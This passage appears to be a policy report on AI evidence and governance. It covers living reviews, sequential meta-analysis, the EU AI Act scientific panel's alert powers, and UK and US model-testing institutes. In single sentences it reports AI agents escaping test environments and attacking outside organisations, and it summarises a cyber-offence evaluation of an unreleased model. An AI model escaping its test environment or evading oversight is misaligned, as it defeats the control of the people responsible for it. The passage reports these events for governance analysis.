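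Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews in health, helped pioneer living reviews but struggled to keep them up to date. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) examined the network's 25 living reviews on the disease. By June 2023, the review teams had updated 8 of them once, 4 more than once, and 13 not at all. The median time from search to publication was 152 days. Teams had promised updates every four to six months for six of the reviews, but kept to that schedule for only one.

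To estimate what readers were missing, De Silva and colleagues also compared 16 of the reviews with a list of trials kept for Australia's national treatment guidelines. The reviews had dealt with 118 of the 241 relevant trials and listed four more as awaiting assessment. They did not mention the other 119, which had more than 36,000 participants in total. Some review authors told De Silva and colleagues that their conclusions still held or that doctors no longer used the treatment, but they had no good way to tell readers.

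Keeping the reviews up to date mainly took people's time. Heron's core team of seven could not keep up with screening, so it recruited 20 volunteers who each agreed to at least three hours a month, or at least 60 hours in total, not counting training. Some other reviews used more than 100 volunteers. De Silva and colleagues interviewed authors who described funding that ran out, colleagues who returned to their normal jobs, and editors who took too long. Cochrane published 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021 within three months, and none of the 13 submitted later. Before the pandemic, Millard, Synnot and colleagues (2019) had noted in *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews* that the method requires both authors and editors to change how they work.

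By June 2017, authors had updated 43% of Cochrane's ordinary reviews from 2010, according to *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence*. Authors updated 48% of the living reviews in about three years, which is better but still low for reviews meant to be kept continuously up to date. Among 204 updated ordinary reviews that pooled results on their main outcome, the conclusion changed in 8. Among the 12 updated living reviews on COVID-19, authors reported changed conclusions in 6. Twelve is a small sample, but it makes sense that frequent updates are more useful when a subject is new.

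Australia's living guidelines on treating COVID-19 show that continuous updating can be done. *Designing, refining and reflecting on 3 years of daily evidence surveillance* reports more than 70 updates, one a week at the peak of the pandemic, with a single information specialist screening the records. The guidelines contained over 200 recommendations, but because these concerned treatments, the specialist could look mainly for randomised trials, which are easy to find in databases. Research on AI is harder to search because a team would have to look for company reports, preprints and test results as well as trials. Its workload would probably be more like Heron's.

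### The risk of testing again and again

Updating a review also raises the risk of a false positive if reviewers retest the data each time. Suppose a regulator will restrict a medical chatbot if pooled trials show that it affects how often patients choose the right treatment. Reviewers test for an effect whenever a new batch of data arrives, and they call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If the chatbot has no effect, a single test has a 5% chance of a false positive, but the chance of getting at least one grows with each additional test.

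If five tests used entirely separate data, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. In a living review, however, each test includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on be the results of equal-sized batches, scaled so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when there is no effect. The test statistic after *k* batches is

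*Z*ₖ = (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₖ) / √*k*

and a result is significant if *Z*ₖ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The correlation between an earlier statistic *Z*ⱼ and a later one *Z*ₖ is √(*j*/*k*), which is 0.89 for the fourth and fifth tests. Allowing for these correlations brings the probability of at least one false positive in five tests down from 23% to about 14%, still almost three times the intended 5%.

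| Number of tests so far | Chance of at least one false positive, testing at 5% each time | *p*-value needed at this test under the O'Brien–Fleming correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.008 |
| 4 | 13% | 0.023 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.041 |

The risk of a false positive keeps growing after the fifth test. *Sequential methods for random-effects meta-analysis* cites the finding that anyone who keeps updating with the ordinary test will eventually get one.

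A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of planned tests, so that each of five tests must reach 1%. This is safe but stricter than necessary, because it doesn't account for the overlap in the data. Statisticians who monitor clinical trials use boundaries that take the overlap into account. With the O'Brien–Fleming boundary in the last column, early tests require extremely strong evidence and the final test is close to the usual standard, which keeps the overall risk at 5%.

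That version requires the team to know in advance how many tests it will run and when. Teams running living reviews seldom know this, so they can use an alpha-spending function, which Lan and DeMets devised. The team first estimates how much data it would need for a firm answer, known as the required or optimum information size. The function then sets how much of the 5% the team may have used by the time a given share of that data has arrived. *Sequential change detection and monitoring of temporal trends in random‐effects meta‐analysis* calls this combination sequential meta-analysis. The Copenhagen Trial Unit built a program for it called Trial Sequential Analysis, according to *Major mistakes or errors in the use of trial sequential analysis*.

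Not every review needs these methods. *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis* quotes advice that the ordinary test may be enough when a review only presents the best current evidence and its authors know that the results may change. Decisions call for more caution, and the corrections are meant for cases such as a regulator acting the first time a result becomes significant. The paper also discusses a bias that arises when early results influence whether anyone runs another study. This could easily happen in AI research, where an alarming first result about a model attracts follow-up work and a dull one gets none.

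These corrections control the error in an average across studies, but the average is useful only if the studies test roughly the same thing. This limitation matters more for AI than for most drugs. If later trials test a much better chatbot, the earlier ones pull the average towards a product that nobody uses any more. A living review of AI should therefore report results separately for each generation of models, or at least check for a trend over time before pooling the results.

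### What AI tools can take over

Screening seems to be the easiest part of a review to hand to AI. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* reports that in one test, GPT-4o kept every study that ended up in the review and cut the simulated screening work by 65% to 85%. It also reports that people using LitQuest, a screening platform, still had to screen an average of 36% of records. At that rate, Heron's team would have screened about 3,000 records instead of more than 8,000.

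These savings can mean missing relevant studies. LitQuest's reported saving of 59% assumes 95% recall, meaning that the tool finds 19 of every 20 relevant studies. At that rate, a review that should include 146 studies would miss about seven. Performance also varies between tools. Across 34 tools, mostly for extracting data and judging risk of bias, average recall was 96%, but precision (the share of a tool's selections that are correct) ranged from 0.2% to 100%. Heron and colleagues add that screening tools may do worse on observational studies than on randomised trials, because observational studies are reported less consistently.

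Extracting data from the chosen studies is harder to check. When GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus extracted the same items independently, they agreed on 87% of them, and 94% of the agreed answers were right. Out of 100 items, a person would know to check the 13 disputed ones, but about five of the other 87 would be wrong and unflagged. Having the models critique each other's answers on the disputed items brought accuracy on those items to only 76%. A careful team would check every disputed item and a random sample of the agreed ones.

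For writing policy briefs, the evidence is less encouraging. Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025), in *Sci2Pol*, tested 13 models on 18 tasks, using 85 scientific papers for which the same researchers had also written a policy brief. Expert-reviewed examples showed four kinds of failure:

- The models left out essential findings, methods or context.
- They invented numbers and causal claims that were not in the paper.
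- Their language was often too technical or wordy for officials.
- Their recommendations were vague and had little support in the evidence.

A checker can catch an invented number by looking for it in the paper. Omissions are harder to catch, because the checker has to know the paper well enough to notice what is missing, and learning it that well takes much of the work the tool was supposed to save. Wu and colleagues improved the results by training models on 639 further pairs of papers and briefs. Afterwards, a fairly small model, Gemma-27B, outscored the much larger GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. But another language model scored the written briefs, and each brief summarised a single paper, which is easier than weighing dozens that conflict.

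Like other research on AI, these tests lag behind the technology. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the figures probably understate what the tools can do now. Even perfect tools would remove only some of the delay. They could have spared Heron's volunteers a lot of screening, but they would not have replaced the lost funding or sped up the editors who held back Cochrane's later updates.

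### Does AI governance have a living review?

*Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025) recommends open, regularly updated living reviews of how people interact with AI systems that remember them and act for them. The recommendation came out of a UK workshop with 13 participants, four of them from regulators. It is a proposal, and it covers only part of what a governance body needs to know.

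Some existing publications have a few features of a living review, but none is one in the medical sense, which would let an outsider repeat the search and see which studies the team left out. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans to update its preliminary report through the year and keeps a version record for its brief. METR revises its estimates of task length as new models come out, but these are its own measurements, not a synthesis. The key updates are syntheses, but their writers choose which developments are important enough to include.

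A review of AI governance labelled "living" may be out of date. Of the 20 Cochrane reviews still in living mode in June 2023, seven had gone more than a year without an update. Officials can judge this better by checking the date of the last search, whether the team has kept to its own schedule, and whether it lists studies it has found but not yet assessed.

A governance body that wanted to commission such a review would do best to keep the question narrow, as the Australians did. A team asking "Does AI regulation work?" would have to sort through too many records of every kind. A small team could keep up with research on whether current chatbots help patients choose the right treatment, provided that somebody paid its members to continue after the initial urgency had passed.

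## The European Union's scientific panel and its legal powers

The European Union's scientific panel can legally require a regulator to make a decision, whereas governments are free to ignore an international assessment or a living review. When the panel sends a formal warning about a general-purpose AI model, the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, normally has two weeks to decide whether to act. The panel itself can't order a company to do anything. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from the makers of these models, test the models and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

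### Who sits on the panel

Article 68 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, provides for the panel. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) lists its tasks as warning the AI Office about risks, helping develop tests of what models can do, and advising on which models carry "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. National authorities can also ask for the panel's help through the AI Office.

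The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. The panel may have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. Each EU country, and each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have at least one citizen on the panel and may have no more than three. Citizens of those 30 countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats. The Commission can leave a country out if no applicant from that country meets the criteria, or if the one-per-country minimum would leave gaps in the panel's expertise.

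According to the European Commission's list of members, citizens of the 30 countries hold 49 seats, one more than the minimum. Every EU country has a member, as do Iceland and Norway, but Liechtenstein has none. The 11 members from elsewhere include Yoshua Bengio, so the panel's views aren't fully independent of the two international assessments that he helps to lead.

During their term, members may not work for a company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one if the contract could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that might reasonably seem to compromise them, including any that arises through close family, and the panel's secretariat must publish the declarations.

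The ban covers the expert's own contracts, but not past jobs or the contracts of the expert's employer. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) wrote a report on loss of control for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Charlotte Stix joined the panel the following June. The wording of the rule doesn't exclude staff of such organisations, even if developers pay their employer or give it access to models. A wider ban would deprive the panel of some of the few people who have tested these models from outside the companies, so published declarations seem the better safeguard. Kai Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, took a similar view before the appointments in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025). He wrote that industry ties need not be a problem if enough members have none and the panel is impartial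 as a group.

The AI Office, which receives the panel's warnings, also provides the panel's secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service. The secretariat manages conflicts of interest, and the panel can adopt its rules of procedure only if the secretariat proposes and agrees to them.

### How a qualified alert works

The panel's formal warning is called a qualified alert. Members can start preparing one at any time without waiting for a request. If at least three members ask, the chair may have the secretariat first organise a hearing with companies or outside researchers, and the hearing's conclusions must be public.

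Under the law, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the panel may issue an alert on either of two grounds. It must have "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions in Article 51 for a model with systemic risk. A model meets those conditions if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The second ground is useful when a model trained with less computation performs as well as much larger ones.

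"Reason to suspect" is a low standard, and it partly resolves the evidence dilemma. The panel only has to show that someone should look into a model, not that the model is dangerous. A mistaken suspicion is likely to have modest consequences. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that, according to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, the Commission always starts by requesting information.

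The members then vote. An alert needs a simple majority of the whole panel, which is 31 of 60, however many take part. In an ordinary vote, not replying therefore has the same effect as voting against. The panel's rules of procedure must also cover voting by silence, in which members who don't object by a deadline count as agreeing. Depending on how the panel writes those rules, 31 votes could be hard or fairly easy to reach.

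*Article 90* also requires each alert to give a contact point for the company, describe the facts and the panel's reasons, and include anything else the panel considers relevant, including information it gathered itself. The panel sends the alert through a secure online system, where it can later correct, change or withdraw it.

The AI Office has two weeks to process the alert, but the period starts only when the alert is complete. If the office asks for more information, the alert counts as incomplete until the panel has provided it. Repeated requests could therefore delay the deadline considerably. If the office decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The secretariat then appoints three panel members to advise on the measures. If the office decides not to act, it closes the alert.

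An alert can lead to four kinds of action:

- **Article 91:** the Commission can require a company to hand over documents and information, with possible fines for answers that are wrong, incomplete or misleading.
- **Article 92:** it can evaluate the model, and may appoint members of the panel to do this on its behalf.
- **Article 93:** it can request that the company take measures to correct the problem.
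- **Article 52:** it can designate the model as having systemic risk. The company must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

The Commission doesn't need an alert to use its powers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, and nothing suggests that an alert prompted them. An alert adds a deadline for deciding whether to act and gives the panel a role in what follows. The implementing regulation sets no time limit for finishing an investigation.

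### How the panel asks for company information

A suspicion about a model is often hard to confirm from outside the company, because the company holds the test results. The panel can't request them directly, so it has to ask the Commission to do so.

A request for information from a company must come from a rapporteur, the panel member in charge of a particular task. At least a third of the panel, or 20 of 60 members, must authorise it. The rapporteur has to show that the task is impossible without the information and that the panel is asking for no more than it needs. The AI Office then considers whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If the Office is satisfied, it may prepare a decision for the Commission, which sends the request to the company.

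The AI Office can reject a request for a company's documents as unnecessary or disproportionate. It can also withhold the documents after the company has supplied them if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality. Before getting access, the rapporteur must promise to use the documents only for the stated purpose and explain how the panel will keep them safe.

| | Qualified alert | Request for company information |
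|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Members, on their own initiative | An appointed rapporteur |
| Support needed on a panel of 60 | 31 members | 20 members |
| Time for the AI Office to decide | Two weeks from a complete alert | Two weeks from a complete request |
| If the office refuses | It closes the alert, with no stated duty to give reasons | It must give the panel its reasons |
| What the member states learn | The office must inform the AI Board before it acts, but not when it closes an alert | The office regularly reports requests and decisions to the AI Board |

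Panel members can start an alert on their own, but only a rapporteur can request company documents, and members don't choose the rapporteur. The regulation assigns that appointment to the Commission in one article and to the secretariat in another. Either way, members who suspect a problem that the Commission isn't interested in may have to make their case from public information.

### What the panel has done so far

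The European Commission took applications from June to September 2025 and appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. *Article 90* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the date the power to issue alerts took effect, so the panel had held that power for about four months by early December.

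Virkkunen called a special meeting for 9 October after AI agents from several companies escaped from tests and attacked outside organisations. The agenda also covered monitorability (how well people can follow what a model is doing) and recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems). According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked both companies about every case in which a model had broken out of its test environment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result.

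On 18 November the chair described the panel's role to the member states, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). Five days later the panel met in person for the first time and discussed the scope of its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. By then, almost a quarter of the members' two-year term had passed.

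The panel doesn't appear to have issued any alerts or opinions. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, showed none, and the Commission's report of the November meeting mentions none. This is fairly strong evidence that the panel has issued no opinions, because the secretariat must publish them promptly unless they would reveal business secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests. The evidence is weaker for alerts, because the regulation doesn't list them among the documents to publish. The page also didn't show any rules of procedure, which the secretariat must publish too. Until the panel has such rules, outsiders can't tell how it would run a vote on an alert.

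An alert might have sped up the questions about this summer's incidents. Virkkunen told reporters on 9 November that the AI Office had sent specific questions about them the previous Friday, 108 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Sources quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said the requests were sent in October. If the panel had submitted a complete alert in mid-August, the office would have had to decide on it by the end of that month, but the panel was only two months old. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily and that the office found them insufficient.

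The episode also shows that the panel can be useful without using its formal powers. Scientists who know how models escape from tests can help officials ask better questions, and the panel doesn't need to vote to give this help. But the AI Office decides whether to ask for it and which suggestions to use, and outsiders can't see what difference the panel made.

It isn't yet clear how far the panel's powers reach when a model is still in testing. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules don't apply during testing unless a model gets out and affects the EU market. If so, an alert about a dangerous model still inside a company's test environment might not lead to any action, even though a warning would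 be most useful then. The dispute may soon become pressing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission could open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, though officially it has only requested information and is still assessing the replies.

### National quotas and specialist skill

Member states had to approve the implementing regulation, and Zenner says they used this power to press the Commission for national quotas. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply someone ready to deal with the most advanced models. He thought earlier EU expert groups had too many generalists, who were far removed from the technology. He wanted the Commission to use the exception in the rules to recruit independent evaluators instead, including people in their twenties and thirties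 who would do much of the work.

The quotas were less restrictive than this suggests. One seat for each represented country accounts for 29 of the 60. The Commission could fill the other 31 more freely, subject to the caps on each country and on outsiders, and it filled 11 of the 12 seats open to outsiders. The quotas are also based on citizenship rather than place of work. Of the three Italian members, one works at Oxford, one works at Cambridge, and only Walter Quattrociocchi lives and works in Italy, according to Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l'AI*. A small country can therefore be represented by a citizen who has spent a career at a leading university abroad. This makes specialists easier to find, but such a member may know little about how the authorities at home work.

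There is a reasonable case for representation. National authorities will have to apply some of the panel's advice, and research by Cash and colleagues on environmental advice suggests that authorities are more likely to use advice if they think the process was fair. Some useful knowledge is also local, such as how well a model's safeguards work in Latvian. Quattrociocchi told Key4biz that the panel uses one of Europe's main resources, its scientific capacity.

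It will be hard to judge whether the quotas have reduced the panel's skill until it publishes some work. Zenner's worry about generalists would apply to some extent even without the quotas. The panel covers subjects from biological weapons to manipulation, so on any one alert, most of the 31 people who have to vote for it will be outside their own field.

### Part-time members and secret documents

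Most members work in universities and do panel work alongside their jobs. The European Commission's regulation provides for payment only to rapporteurs and contributors, and only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative can't count on being paid. This probably matters little to a professor on a full salary, but it may well matter to a younger independent researcher, the kind of member Zenner hoped would put in the hours. Leaving this work unpaid seems odd, because the panel's independence from the Commission matters most when it prepares alerts on its own initiative.

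Confidentiality creates a harder problem because only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see documents that a company has supplied at the panel's request. If those documents contained test results showing that a model can help people carry out serious cyberattacks, all three could vote for an alert, but at least 28 other members would have to support it without having seen the results. The rapporteur could describe the danger in general terms, but the confidentiality rules appear to rule out sharing the details colleagues would need to check it.

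The restriction is reasonable because documents about a model's weaknesses would be valuable to criminals and foreign governments, and 60 part-time experts in many countries would be difficult to protect. Companies might also be less open with the Commission if they expected so many people to read their answers. As a compromise, a few more members with the right expertise could read the evidence in a secure room and tell the others whether it supports the alert. The Commission would probably have to amend the regulation to allow this.

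### The Commission's freedom not to act

The AI Act is not entirely consistent about what should follow an alert. Its introductory text, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". But Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. Recitals help to interpret an EU law but don't impose duties, so Article 90's weaker wording prevails. The implementing regulation confirms this by allowing the AI Office to close an alert without taking measures.

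The AI Office needs some freedom to decide how to respond to an alert. Panel members don't answer to voters, they may be wrong, and the office may already be investigating the same model. If every alert led automatically to an investigation, 31 scientists could decide how the office spent its time. Members might also become more reluctant to vote for an alert if they knew it would start a long legal process.

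The office can close an alert without explaining why, although it has to give reasons when it refuses a request for documents, which is usually a smaller matter. The Commission is also under political pressure. Bloomberg notes that investigating OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tension with the United States, whose president has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. If the office closed a well-founded alert to avoid a trade dispute, the regulation wouldn't require it to tell the panel, the member states or the public.

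The Commission could fix much of this by requiring the AI Office to give the panel and the AI Board written reasons whenever it closes an alert, and to publish a version without business secrets. The office could still disagree with the panel. It should publish only after it has decided, since news of an unproven alert could harm a company that has done nothing wrong.

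## Government institutes that test models and commission research

The EU's scientific panel can see a company's test results only if the Commission asks for them. The UK and the US have institutes whose staff test AI models, often before the public can use them. A government that tests models itself can have results within days of a model's announcement, far sooner than any assessment panel or living review. But neither institute can force a company to hand over a model.

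### The British and American institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and doesn't regulate anyone. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether it would gain binding regulatory functions. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

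The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that no statute sets out the center's duties, so an administration can change them fairly easily.

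The British and American institutes differ greatly in size. The British figures below come from the AI Security Institute and AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and the American figures come from Transformer. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the official tasks.

| | UK AISI | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Power to compel developers | None | None |
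| Funding | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, besides policy and operations teams | Less than a third of AISI's total |
| Main subjects of tests | Cyber, chemical and biological risks, safeguards, alignment, autonomy, influence on people | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, and foreign models, including hidden backdoors in them |

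Both institutes get unreleased models through voluntary agreements. CAISI signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It also renegotiated its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to suit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because an ordinary version might refuse to write an attack that it is able to write, and the tester would not learn of the ability.

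Officials can see results that the public never does. Experts from across the US government may take part in CAISI's tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow for classified testing. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described the halt as still in place in November. AISI publishes several posts in most months, but it says its work is too sensitive for it to publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives.

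### How a test of Claude Mythos Preview reached businesses

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks worldwide. AISI was the only government organisation outside the US to receive the model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In its public account of the tests, AISI doesn't say when it received the model, on what conditions, or whether Anthropic saw the results before publication.

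The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In the second, a model has to attack a simulated network. One simulation, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company's network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It could not complete "Cooling Tower", another simulation, which includes industrial control systems.

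The main limitation, which AISI acknowledged, was that the simulated networks had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. The tests therefore couldn't show whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement. Two days later, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, used them in an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). The ministers wrote that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before, but did not mention that the test networks were undefended.

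They also wrote that, by AISI's assessment, the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. This figure isn't in the evaluation, and AISI didn't publicly explain its estimates until May. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* dates the eight-month estimate to November 2025 and reports a February 2026 internal estimate of 4.7 months. Both estimates concern the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, measured on AISI's own narrow set of tasks, rather than AI capabilities in general.

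Doubling every 4.7 months means roughly 6-fold growth over a year, compared with 8-fold for doubling every 4 months. The ministers may have had a newer estimate that included Mythos Preview, but an outsider can't tell. Any such estimate would have been shaky, because only six of AISI's tasks take a human eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tasks could no longer measure its limit.

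On 21 April, Natalie Black, a director at Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, wrote to the operators of essential services that Ofcom supervises and told them to assess the risks from frontier models and take appropriate measures. *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026) cited the same evaluation but described Mythos as "incrementally" more capable at exploiting vulnerabilities, where AISI had written "a step up". A business that received both letters would have had to read the evaluation to find out how big the change was.

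The whole process took only two weeks. The loose wording probably did little harm, because Kendall and Jarvis told businesses to take the precautions the government already recommended against ordinary attacks, such as updating software and keeping backups. The evaluation seems to have changed how urgently officials wrote more than what they asked for. If they had been deciding whether to restrict the model, the difference between "substantially" and "incrementally" would have mattered much more. Black promised to review the operators' progress, but the available record ends with the two letters, which can't show whether anyone improved their defences.

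Later results supported one part of the ministers' warning, that the threat would not be confined to one company. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. Its similar scores could equally mean that OpenAI had caught up or that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics concluded Anthropic had exaggerated.

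### Which other decisions the institutes influenced

The AI Security Institute (2026) sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page letter dated 29 November, and he quoted it to a parliamentary committee the next day. The institute believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it remained "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI and made AI the priority for the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The institute will publish proposals for international standards, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

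It's hard to know how much of this the letter caused. A cyberattack had forced Department for Work and Pensions services offline the week before, and Burnham believed the attackers had used AI. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who thought it took both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

CAISI appears to have had much less influence on the main US decisions of 2026. In June the Commerce Department temporarily restricted exports of two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the models days before Anthropic took them offline, but that the outcome depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI also had little part in the decision to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Much of this account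 comes from press reports of private discussions, so it may understate what officials learned from the tests.

Transformer attributes the problem partly to law, since nobody in the US government or the companies has to listen to CAISI, but the same is true of AISI. Personal access to decision-makers may explain more of the difference. In mid-2026 AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director had come from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Transformer also notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an institute that does classified work may find flaws that never appear in company documents.

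### How governments commission research

Testing teams can measure what a model does now, but some questions need years of research by people outside government. AISI published a research agenda in May 2025 to tell these researchers which questions it wanted answered, and it funds work on its priorities through grants.

The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. The UK government's call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, gave priority to research on how to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even when they attempt to, and on how to design systems that don't attempt such actions. The project announced its first 60 grants in February 2026, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The £27 million available would average about £450,000 per project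 if all of it went to those 60, and the upper limit is £1 million per project.

About a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding, £5.6 million, comes from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. This creates a conflict of interest, because the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests OpenAI's models. The conflict is limited, since the grants pay outside researchers and not the people who run the tests. The programme, one of AISI's flagships, would still lose funding if OpenAI withdrew. Researchers may also find it hard to plan careers around the programme. AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute does expect to offer other academic grants.

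Other commissions have been smaller or narrower:

- AISI made 20 grants for "systemic" AI safety, meaning the safety of the wider society that uses AI, in April 2025. The call offered up to £200,000 each, so the total was at most £4 million.
- It has offered bounties for new tests of dangerous capabilities, which let it buy a specific product without funding a whole project.
- The Treasury plans to spend £10 million a year on studying how AI will change jobs and industry, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

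A grant usually leaves the researcher free to choose the method. A government that wants more control can put out a tender, in which it specifies the work and suppliers compete to do it. Governments can also borrow experts, who can answer ministers' follow-up questions. A 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes provides for transfers of expert staff, according to the AI Security Institute.

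There is little evidence so far that the commissioned research has influenced policy. In 2024 AISI paid the research group Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about the automation of their own work, and in 2026 the institute briefed Burnham on the same subject. AISI was evidently still interested in the question, but this doesn't show that the interviews informed its advice. The 60 alignment projects are too recent to judge. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes companies using AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards, but those findings come from AISI's own tests, not from research it commissioned, and a government is not a neutral judge of its own institute.

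### Joint tests and agreement between testers

Ten governments share methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations*. China, whose companies make the best open-weight models, is not a member.

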